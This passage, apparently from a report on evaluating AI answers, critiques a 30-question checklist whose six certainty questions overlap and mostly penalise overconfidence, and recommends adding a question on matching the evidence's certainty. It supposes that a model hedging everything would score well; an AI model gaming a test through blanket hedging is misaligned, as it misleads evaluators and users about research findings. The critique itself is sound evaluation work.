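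Those figures cover all 30 questions and every kind of error, so they don't show how well the six certainty questions work, and nobody has tried the list on scientific abstracts. The six questions also overlap. Several check, in nearly the same way, whether an answer states uncertain things as facts, and almost all look for too much certainty rather than too little. A model that hedged everything would therefore do well on most of them. A companion list for answers based on retrieved passages includes a more balanced question: whether the answer reflects the certainty of the evidence without adding "unwarranted confidence or ambiguity". Anyone testing answers about research should add that question, because otherwise the test will reward a model for doubting the proof.
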